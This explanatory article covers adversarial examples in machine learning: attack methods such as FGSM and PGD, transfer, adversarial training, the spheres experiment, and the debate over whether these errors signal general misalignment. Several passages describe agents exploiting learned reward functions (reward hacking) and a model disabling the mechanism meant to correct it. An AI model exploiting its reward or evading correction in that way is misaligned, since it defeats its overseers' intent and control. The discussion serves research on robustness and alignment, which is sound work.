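# Adversarial examples: evidence of general misalignment or a narrow defect of machine vision?

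## What an adversarial example is and what the dispute was about

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would judge it the same as before. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the colour values of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see. GoogLeNet, one of the best image models of its day, had classified the original correctly but labelled the altered version "gibbon".

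From about 2016, researchers disagreed over what adversarial examples meant. Some took them as evidence that trained models in general fail to learn the concepts their designers intended, and that this failure will appear whenever something searches hard for it. Others saw a limited fault of image classifiers that better data or architectures would eventually fix.

### The definition

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters, written θ, until it gives the right labels on a large collection of examples. Suppose f gives x its correct label y. An adversarial example is then an input x + δ such that

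f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Much of the work on images uses the maximum norm, under which no value may change by more than ε. Other work uses the Euclidean norm or the sum of the absolute changes. With a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, the attacker may shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

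The formula uses the budget as a proxy for the requirement that a human observer would still answer y, which works only while ε is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so an earlier claim of 70% accuracy under a budget of 0.7 could not be right. The budget is also too strict in other respects, because many changes that people ignore, such as a slight rotation, are very large when measured pixel by pixel.

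Not every definition of the term includes a budget. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, noted that the field has no agreed definition and preferred to count any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) introduced that wording. The looser definition makes sense for security work because a real attacker may not care whether a change is visible. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. But a budget is useful for studying what a model has learned, even without a plausible attacker. If a change too small to matter to anyone flips the label, the classifier is computing something different from what people mean by "panda".

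### The discovery

Attacks of this general kind are older than deep learning. Goodfellow (2017) begins his timeline in 2004, with a method for evading spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes early attacks on linear classifiers and also uses spam as the running example. In 2013 two groups extended these attacks to neural networks.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treated the attack as an optimization problem. The classifiers it studied give each input a score, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate", and the attacker lowers the score step by step while staying within a fixed distance of the original. On handwritten digits, the method made a linear classifier label a "3" as a "7", although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. The main test used malware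 in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in the file's structure, and since removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. The attack worked much less well on neural networks at first, because their score was nearly flat over large regions and gave the search no slope to follow. It succeeded once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files.

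Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the phenomenon to large image classifiers and made it famous. They looked for the smallest perturbation r that gives an image a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel kept in its valid range. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimizer. Against AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, they turned one correctly labelled picture after another into an "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had picked the pictures at random, and they found such a perturbation for every sample they tried, on every network in the study.

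The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 made a small two-layer network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, made the same network misclassify 5% of them.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues supplied both a cheap way to find bad directions and a theory of why they exist. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss tells the trainer how to adjust each parameter to bring the loss down. The same calculation, applied to the pixels in place of the parameters, tells an attacker how to adjust the image to drive the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget:

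x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The method needs a single gradient computation. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the published altered picture is identical to the original when stored in 8 bits, because the alteration exists only in the more precise numbers that enter the network.

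A linear classifier shows the mechanism. Let it multiply each of 3,072 input values by a weight, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. A single move takes only about 0.0003 off the total. But all the moves pull the same way, and together they shift the score by

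3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored +0.5 for "cat" now scores −0.46. If the attacker instead picks the signs at random, most of the moves cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The worst direction is therefore about 55 times as damaging as a random one that changes each pixel by the same amount. For n inputs whose weights all have the same size m, the worst case is εmn and random signs give roughly εm√n, so the ratio is √n. The ratio is smaller when the weights are uneven, and it falls to 1 if only one weight is nonzero. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and weights of equal size, it is close to 390, which partly explains why noise is such a poor test for this fault.

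The theory is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model of this type, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with a budget of 0.25, which people could still read easily. They also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but this claim has weaker support. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. The theory implies that an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above proves that a model needs no exotic nonlinearity to have adversarial examples,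 but it doesn't establish why deep networks have them.

### Transfer

Separately trained networks share errors to a surprising degree, given that training starts from random parameters. The tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it between networks with different numbers of layers, and between networks trained on two halves of MNIST that shared no images. Examples made for one two-layer network fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, while examples made for the smaller one fooled the larger less than 7% of the time. Later attacks with larger budgets transferred much better. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network twice from different random starts, examples made for the first copy reduced the second's accuracy to 0.0%.

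Transfer lets an attacker work without access to the target. Biggio and colleagues had already shown this with PDF files, where a substitute detector trained on just 100 samples labelled by the real one served the attacker nearly as well as the real one. Transfer matters to the dispute because errors that recur across models cannot be accidents of a single training run. They must come from something the models share, whether the data, the training method or the task. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. They reported that when a deep network and a simple linear one both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time. A non-linear model of a different type (a radial basis function network) agreed with the deep network in only 54% of such cases, so the hypothesis seems to explain much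 of the transfer but not all of it. A rival account attributes transfer to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run the strongest attack they have and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors, and there is no way to tell from the result how many more.

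FGSM is a weak attack for this purpose because it takes one large step in a direction that was best only at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

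They also gave the defence its standard form. Ordinary training chooses the parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training chooses the parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem and the outer minimization is the trainer's. In each round, the trainer runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images instead of the originals. A classical theorem guarantees that this update reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

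The table gives their large network's accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

As the middle row shows, a researcher who both trained and tested against FGSM would have reported a robust accuracy of 95%, when the true figure was zero. The network had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Training on PGD examples did much better, but it lowered standard accuracy by eight points and still left more than half of the test images open to attack. Under PGD training, the smallest MNIST networks learned nothing and gave every image the same label, while larger ones trained successfully. The best MNIST network kept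 89% accuracy against the strongest attack in the study, and Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks might be within reach.

### Two readings and two questions

Two related kinds of failure, distribution shift and specification gaming, come up throughout the dispute. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter present this as normal when machine learning is used in practice. Specification gaming is achieving the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend.

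The general-misalignment reading groups adversarial examples with these cases. Training selects for correct labels on a sample of inputs, and a great many functions pass that test. The function that training produces matches the intended concept on ordinary inputs but differs from it on others, and a search for errors finds those other inputs. This argument does not depend on the inputs being images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared good test performance to a Potemkin village, and Mądry said in his talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens* that the problem was not only about security, since models generalize less reliably than people had thought. The narrow-defect reading treats adversarial examples as a limited fault, either confined to vision or removable by ordinary progress.

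The choice between general misalignment and a narrow defect combines two questions. One, about scope, is whether the fault belongs to vision models or to learned models generally. The other, about persistence, is whether the fault goes away as data, models and methods improve. Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other.

One view is that the fault is general and lasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took this view in a 2018 exchange reproduced in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He expected anything learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, and he did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took a second view in reply, that the fault is general but removable. He guessed that classifying every perturbed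 image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most natural images, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

The fault may also be narrow and removable. It could, for instance, be a by-product of convolutional networks, the architecture that dominated image recognition in those years. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* wrote that the excessive weight on fine pixel detail "seems specific to convnets".

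The fault could also be both narrow and lasting, though this is the least familiar combination. Images have thousands of continuous values that an attacker can change independently. If this geometry is the cause, the fault could be permanent for images and absent where inputs are few or discrete. David Choi raised a similar possibility at a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. According to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he wondered whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, where most points of any region lie near its surface and hence near a decision boundary. The notes also include the question of whether ten million training images are too few, in which case the fault would be removable.

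The two labels therefore overlap. Christiano's position counts as general misalignment if the test is how widely the fault occurs, and as a narrow defect if the test is whether it persists, so two people could agree with all of it and still classify it differently. "Removable" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the fault disappears as models grow and train in the usual way, or only that a targeted remedy such as adversarial training can fix it. The second claim is much weaker, because a targeted remedy requires somebody to specify in advance which perturbations count. For a photograph, a budget of 8/255 is at least a usable answer, but it is far from obvious what the corresponding budget would be for a model that judges whether a plan is good.

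## The argument that adversarial examples reveal general misalignment

Proponents of the general-misalignment reading argue that an image classifier and a model that judges plans are the same kind of thing, because each is a function fitted to human judgments on a sample of cases. They reason that if small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, then some bad plan can pass for a good one, and an advanced AI system would search for such plans. The argument has five premises.

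1. Close to ordinary inputs, a learned function gives different answers from the concept its designers intended.
2. Testing on ordinary inputs does not show the difference.
3. The difference comes from learning by example, and has nothing specially to do with vision.
4. A strong search finds the inputs on which function and concept differ.
5. Advanced AI systems will contain such searches, aimed at the scores that learned functions give.

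If all five hold, an advanced system will find outcomes that its learned judge rates highly but people would reject. Experiments on image classifiers bear directly on the claims about nearby differences and about testing, but are much weaker evidence about what future systems will contain.

### From pixels to learned functions

The claim that learned functions go wrong close to ordinary inputs has the best support, since Szegedy and colleagues found a successful perturbation for every image they tried. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis concludes more generally that people may think they have trained a machine to recognize birds when it has really learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that excludes many obvious birds and includes many obvious non-birds. The claim would fail if the model agreed with the human concept after all, either because the altered pictures had really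 changed class or because people made the same mistakes when someone searched for human errors just as carefully.

Ordinary testing misses these errors because it measures an average. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, noted that most machine learning work has traditionally assumed independent and identically distributed data, meaning that every example is a separate draw from one fixed source. Write c for the intended concept and D for that source. A test set then estimates

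Pr over x drawn from D of [ f(x) = c(x) ],

while an attacker only needs one x′ near x with f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The first quantity can be close to 1 even if such an x′ exists beside every x.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network made no errors on a large random test but still misclassified some points. The task was to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. In many dimensions, a network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million test points, so its true error rate was very probably below 3 in 10 million. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that should have fitted between the spheres, but most of its axes were too short or too long. The boundary therefore cut through the spheres and left misclassified points on them. Random sampling didn't find these errors, even though the test points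 came from the same spheres.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary test scores did not reliably predict robust accuracy, since the network with the highest standard accuracy misclassified almost every image under PGD attack. If test scores did reliably predict robust accuracy, that would count against the premise about testing.

The premise about the cause is harder to establish. The argument for it is that many functions fit the same training examples, whatever the examples depict, so the architecture and training method determine which function the model learns.

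Early experiments outside image labelling gave the argument partial support. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies, the functions that choose an agent's next action, in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to collect reward. According to OpenAI, changes too subtle for a person to notice could make an agent move its Pong paddle down when it should go up, or stop it from spotting enemies in Seaquest. Three widely used training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) all produced vulnerable agents. These agents took the screen image as input, so the experiments show that the fault is not limited to labelling but leave open whether it is limited to images. The malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked are better evidence on that point, because they counted keywords rather than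 processing images. By 2023, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, could also cite successful attacks on superhuman game-playing systems and on language models.

The premise that learning from examples causes the fault could be false in two ways. The fault would be narrower than the argument requires if models trained on other kinds of data resisted equally strong attacks, or if a new architecture fixed image models without changing how they learn. It would be wider if classifiers that people had programmed by hand shared it, which would hardly reassure anyone who worries about advanced AI.

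### Search and learned objectives

An error that is rare among ordinary inputs can become almost certain under search. Suppose a learned judge scores plans correctly except for one in a million, which is worthless but gets a higher score than any good plan. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of ten random plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a worthless plan because of such an error. A planner that picks from ten million will come across ten of these errors on average, and its chance of avoiding them all is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The judge is equally accurate in both cases. A planner that follows the slope of the score, as FGSM and PGD do, can search for such errors directly instead of relying on chance.

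Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Their running example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. This is specification gaming (they called it reward hacking), and it doesn't involve adversarial examples, because the reward function works as written and the designers wrote the wrong one. Under "Abstract Rewards" they described another way an agent could come to exploit its reward function. Sophisticated rewards will have to refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks may have to learn, and neural networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Designers could therefore label every training case correctly and still end up with a reward function that an agent can exploit.

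"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why adversarial examples can be a problem even without a human attacker. A learning agent already has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, since it will use any flaw that raises the reward, whatever the designers intended. The agent may be powerful, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. The paper proposes adversarial training, and also making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and a human rates low. It does not claim that either would be enough, since adversarial examples are "just one manifestation of reward hacking", and it acknowledges that the problem might not occur in simple systems.

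Five years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) stated the connection with less hedging. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The group argued that an agent tasked with maximizing a utility function defined by a neural network has an incentive to "find and exploit any errors in the learned utility proxy". They compared these errors to adversarial examples and treated robustness to optimizers and adversarial robustness as one property. They advised testing learned reward functions regularly for loopholes.

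*Unsolved Problems* also urges researchers to stop concentrating on small changes measured by a norm, because a malicious program need not look like any particular harmless one, and somebody who wants to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a sequel of sorts, goes further and argues that an optimizer's attacks may be plainly visible and that there may be no human in the loop to notice them. In its central case, one AI encodes a proxy for human values and another acts to score well on it. The paper also suggests, more hopefully, that if gaming the proxy becomes difficult enough, the optimizer may have to pursue the objective properly.

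Widening the definition in this way means the argument needs another premise. The experiments show errors within a small distance of ordinary inputs, but an optimizer may search at any distance. Supporters must therefore assume that a function that is wrong so close to its training data will be at least as unreliable far from it. This is plausible, because the data constrain the function even less there, but the experiments don't show it. Likewise, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would not settle the question, because that result doesn't cover larger changes.

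The searcher is also limited. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent usually cannot feed its reward model any input it likes, and must bring about the misleading observations in its environment. A robot, for example, cannot set every pixel of its camera feed, as someone attacking a photograph can. Gleave and McLean added that much depends on what the searcher knows about the model it is exploiting, and that in practice the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. But they thought the danger was greatest when a learned overseer gives feedback to a system in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explains that the training process then rewards any exploitation of the overseer.

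One could test the search premise by strengthening the search and checking whether true quality keeps rising with the score. If quality kept rising at every search strength, the premise would be false. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models whose text scored very highly under a learned reward function but badly with human raters, although such results don't establish that the cause is the same as in image classifiers.

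The claim that advanced systems will contain such searches would fail if developers could build those systems without optimizing hard against any learned score, for instance by having them imitate people. Researchers are still working on the problem, however. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that agents can exploit even small imperfections in a reward, and trains them against a set of plausible rewards instead of one.

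### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Besides the five premises, the argument requires that the errors persist in systems powerful enough for the conclusion to matter. According to Gleave and McLean, safety researchers had often assumed that systems would become robust as they grew more capable.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2018, in the comments on *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's plans that he had endorsed as reasonable. Christiano planned to train a system that cooperates with its human overseers, use it to help oversee a more capable successor, and repeat. This would work only if training on human judgments produced a system that conformed to them.

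Yudkowsky thought it would not. He wrote that training a system to minimize a loss L produces something that minimizes some of L and has weird squiggles around typical-looking inputs. The squiggles are inputs that look like ordinary training data but were not in it, and that break the intended labelling. He argued that a powerful system would run into them through its own activity, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them.

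Yudkowsky predicted that, by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, Goodfellow would not have produced a competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent that was free of squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He added that he would recommend giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow thought he could use the money.

Yudkowsky also cited the history of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow invented. They train one network to produce realistic data and another to tell it from the real thing. Yudkowsky argued that if training reliably produced the intended result, GANs would have worked almost at once and become stable within six months. Christiano answered that, by Goodfellow's account, they had worked on the night he thought of them, and that their later instability was what one would expect in theory.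 Christiano was comfortable with a lot of tinkering, as long as the work did not grow in proportion to the cost of the AI project and did not have to wait until the end.

Christiano said he did not really know what "squiggles" meant. He agreed that there was no reason to expect a model trained on normal inputs to perform well when exposed to powerful optimization. He planned instead to train the model on the inputs that the system generates, so that each failure becomes training data, and to keep training as those inputs change.

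For adversarial examples in particular, he guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano worried more about failures that leave no chance to retrain, such as a model dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. He did not think this problem was about squiggles, because a model can avoid irreversible harm without reproducing the intended function exactly. Designers could therefore leave a very wide margin around anything catastrophic. He hoped that keeping this margin would not make the intended task much harder, and that training could select for models that keep it. A commenter objected that an AI with a job as large as preventing nuclear war cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, bounded task, because that concern enters into all of its reasoning.

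Elsewhere, Christiano named worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that AI built by existing methods might be impossible to align. Later in the thread, he wrote that perfect adversarial training, which would find every possible mistake, was unachievable.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's was conditional on "enough" capacity and data, and Yudkowsky's concerned amounts that a real project could obtain, so both would be right if the necessary amount were enormous. They also covered different errors. Adversarial training against small perturbations could succeed completely, as Christiano expected, and a powerful search could still find failures of some other kind, as Yudkowsky expected. Only a result about how much capacity and data are needed, or about errors that nobody had trained against, would distinguish the two predictions. The later experiments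 on scale bear on Christiano's narrower prediction.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis called the robustness of machine learning potentially "a key crux" for views about the future of intelligent life, and leaned cautiously towards thinking that models' vulnerability to adversarial examples could be fixed. A commenter doubted that adversarial training treats more than the symptoms. The commenter also saw no way to apply it to human values, because it needs correct labels for the altered cases. Trainers assume that a slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, but to label cases about values they would have to ask people about arbitrary situations. That is slow, and people's own judgments may contain adversarial examples.

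### Unintended features and unintended goals

Adversarial examples directly support the fairly modest claim that models rely on features nobody intended. The claim that models would pursue unintended goals is much stronger. A classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" is not trying to achieve anything, so evidence about it supports the stronger claim only when combined with the premises about search.

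Goodfellow makes only the modest claim. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) summarizes the lesson of his 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy as being that models learn potentially misleading correlations instead of the features that define a class. In his article on misconceptions, Goodfellow hoped that work on the problem would give algorithms "a more accurate understanding of the tasks they solve".

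The 2017 OpenAI post, which he co-wrote, related adversarial examples to the problem of ensuring that agents much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended, but it did not claim that adversarial examples reveal general misalignment. It offered them as a way to get "some traction" on the problem, because even simple algorithms already behave in ways that nobody intends. This makes adversarial examples a practice problem, but it does not follow that a classifier's mistakes reveal what an advanced agent would want.

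Amodei et al. and Hendrycks et al. made a conditional claim about what agents would pursue. In their scenario, the agent pursues the learned score it was given, and that score departs from what people wanted. The result can be bad even if the agent never acquires a goal of its own.

Yudkowsky took the argument furthest, suggesting that squiggles that grew large enough might correspond to "daemons", or unintended optimizers inside a trained system. He gave the example of natural selection, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans who want many other things. But that example is about what a selection process puts into a mind, and an image classifier's sensitivity to pixels adds little evidence about that.

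Another position falls between those about features and those about goals. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, addresses a system that performs well in training but behaves in a highly unacceptable way on some input after deployment. This failure has the structure of an adversarial example, except that the input leads to a bad course of action instead of a wrong label. It can happen whether or not the system has a goal that explains it.

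Stanislav Fort drew the analogy between adversarial examples and misalignment at greatest length in a 2024 essay, one of those collected under AI Alignment Forum's *Adversarial Examples (AI)*. He argued that people can recognise what they see but cannot write down how they do it, so they teach machines with labelled pictures. This works remarkably well on average, and the machine's labels match people's even when the pictures contain heavy random noise. Yet an attacker can take a picture that a model classifies as a tortoise with 80% confidence and alter it so that the same model classifies it as a tank with 99.999% confidence. Fort expected similar failures with human values, which are also implicit and which developers convey by similarly crude means.

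He inferred the difficulty of the larger problem from the difficulty of the smaller one, and did not claim to have observed unintended goals. He compared adversarial training, which removes mistakes one at a time, with the guardrails on AI systems that users routinely get around. He also cited Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks, who had told a safety workshop that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere".

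Fort concluded that researchers will have to solve the vision problem on the way to aligning AI. This follows only if safety requires a machine to match a human function on every input a search might reach. Christiano proposed a wide margin as a way to manage with less, and designers might also restrict the search. The analogy is also loose because anyone can tell at a glance that the tortoise is still a tortoise, but people disagree about whether a plan is good and may not find out for years. A model may therefore misjudge a plan because the human labels are wrong, which is not why it misjudges the tortoise.

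## The argument that adversarial examples are a narrow defect

People who call adversarial examples a narrow defect disagree about its cause, and so about how to fix it. Their explanations fall into five groups.

| Proposed cause | Scope | Persistence | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting, or too little data | Any learned model | Removable with more examples | Models trained on different examples make different errors |
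| High-dimensional geometry | Any model with many continuous inputs | Lasting, unless errors fall almost to zero | The fault disappears when inputs are few |
| Ordinary test error | Any model that makes errors | Fades as error rates fall | More accurate models are more robust |
| Convolutional networks | One architecture | Removable by replacing it | Other kinds of model resist equally strong attacks |
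| Pixels as input | Images | Lasting for images | Models of other data resist |

Only the last two explanations are narrow in scope. The others would apply equally to a model that judges plans and one that labels photographs. They still belong to the narrow-defect reading because, if they are right, the fault has a mundane cause and reveals nothing further about what models learn.

### Too little data

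Adversarial examples might be caused by overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis calls this the obvious first guess and compares a network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs in cases the tests don't cover. On this view, adding training examples is like adding tests.

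Davis objects that adversarial examples transfer, even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, whereas two hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bug. Overfitting also normally produces a gap between performance on training data and on new data, but adversarial examples appeared in an experiment with artificial data where that gap had almost disappeared.

### Two spheres

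*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first circulated as "Adversarial Spheres", describes the spheres experiment mentioned earlier. The points lay in 500 dimensions on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million different points, made no mistakes on 10 million fresh points from each sphere.

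They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after every step so that it stays on its own sphere. Every point the attack finds is a legitimate data point with a known label, so nobody needs a perturbation budget to stand in for human judgment. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

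A simpler network in the same study, the one with the ellipsoidal boundary described earlier, makes it possible to see how a model can be so accurate and still so wrong. After a suitable rotation of the input z, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" if the sum is above 1. It is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. But a typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the sum comes out close to the average of the α's multiplied by the squared radius. If that average is 0.8, typical inner points score about 0.8 and typical outer points about 1.35, and both get the right answer however badly the individual α's are off. An attacker moves the point towards an axis on which α is, say, 1.2. An inner point lying entirely along that axis scores 1.2, and the network calls it "outer". Gilmer and colleagues report that 325 of the 500 α's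 were outside the permitted range after training on a million points (a figure caption gives 394).

They also proved that any model with a given error rate has errors nearby. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the model misclassifies and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With μ = 1% and n = 500, this gives 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. To double the distance, the model would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

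The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are placed. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches within about 0.10 of the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five training-set sizes and four random starts for each combination. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was about as large as the theorem allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like the simple one, so it is hard to blame the nearby errors on a flaw in any particular architecture.

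### Why both sides can claim the result

On the narrow-defect reading, the spheres experiment explains adversarial examples without any special pathology of neural networks, because a tiny rate of ordinary error is enough to produce them in many dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, though a failed attack does not prove that there are none. The defect can also be cured, since the simple network got all 500 axes right when it was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points.

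Supporters of the general-misalignment reading can point out that the spheres involve no pixels and the networks no convolutions. The task is very simple, yet a model whose error rate was too low to measure had still learned the wrong rule. Training on 50 million points did not fix the two-hidden-layer network. Training can even make a correct network wrong. Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network at settings that made no errors and kept training it. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

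The theorem doesn't settle this, because it starts from an error rate and doesn't explain where the errors come from. Gilmer and colleagues say that their result turns the question of why models are vulnerable into the question of why they make a small number of errors at all. On the general-misalignment reading, models make those errors because training does not select for the intended concept, a possibility the theorem leaves open.

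High dimension doesn't force a model to make errors in this task either. A rule that measured the length of the input and drew the line at 1.15 would classify points on both spheres correctly, even after any shift smaller than 0.15. Davis remarks that a person wouldn't need a million examples to notice that every length is either 1 or 1.3. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that separates the spheres without being given length as a feature. It links points that are closer together than a threshold slightly above √2, the typical distance between two random points on the inner sphere. Inner points then all link to one another, while outer points, which are further apart, stay isolated. A small shift of the test point doesn't change its links, so the resulting classifier is robust.

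If a model has rare errors, geometry therefore explains why they are close by. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not account for adversarial examples in practice by itself. Real data may have enough structure to avoid the worst case.

### Whether vulnerability and test error are one problem

If the spheres were a good model of photographs, adversarial vulnerability would be test error measured in another way. In the comments on *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, a forum post of advice from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, a user named catherio reported that a group of researchers had begun to think vulnerability and test error were "inextricably linked" and perhaps not separate problems at all. Catherio cited the spheres paper as the main evidence, and expected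 any model built mostly from linear units to have adversarial examples in high dimensions if it made any errors.

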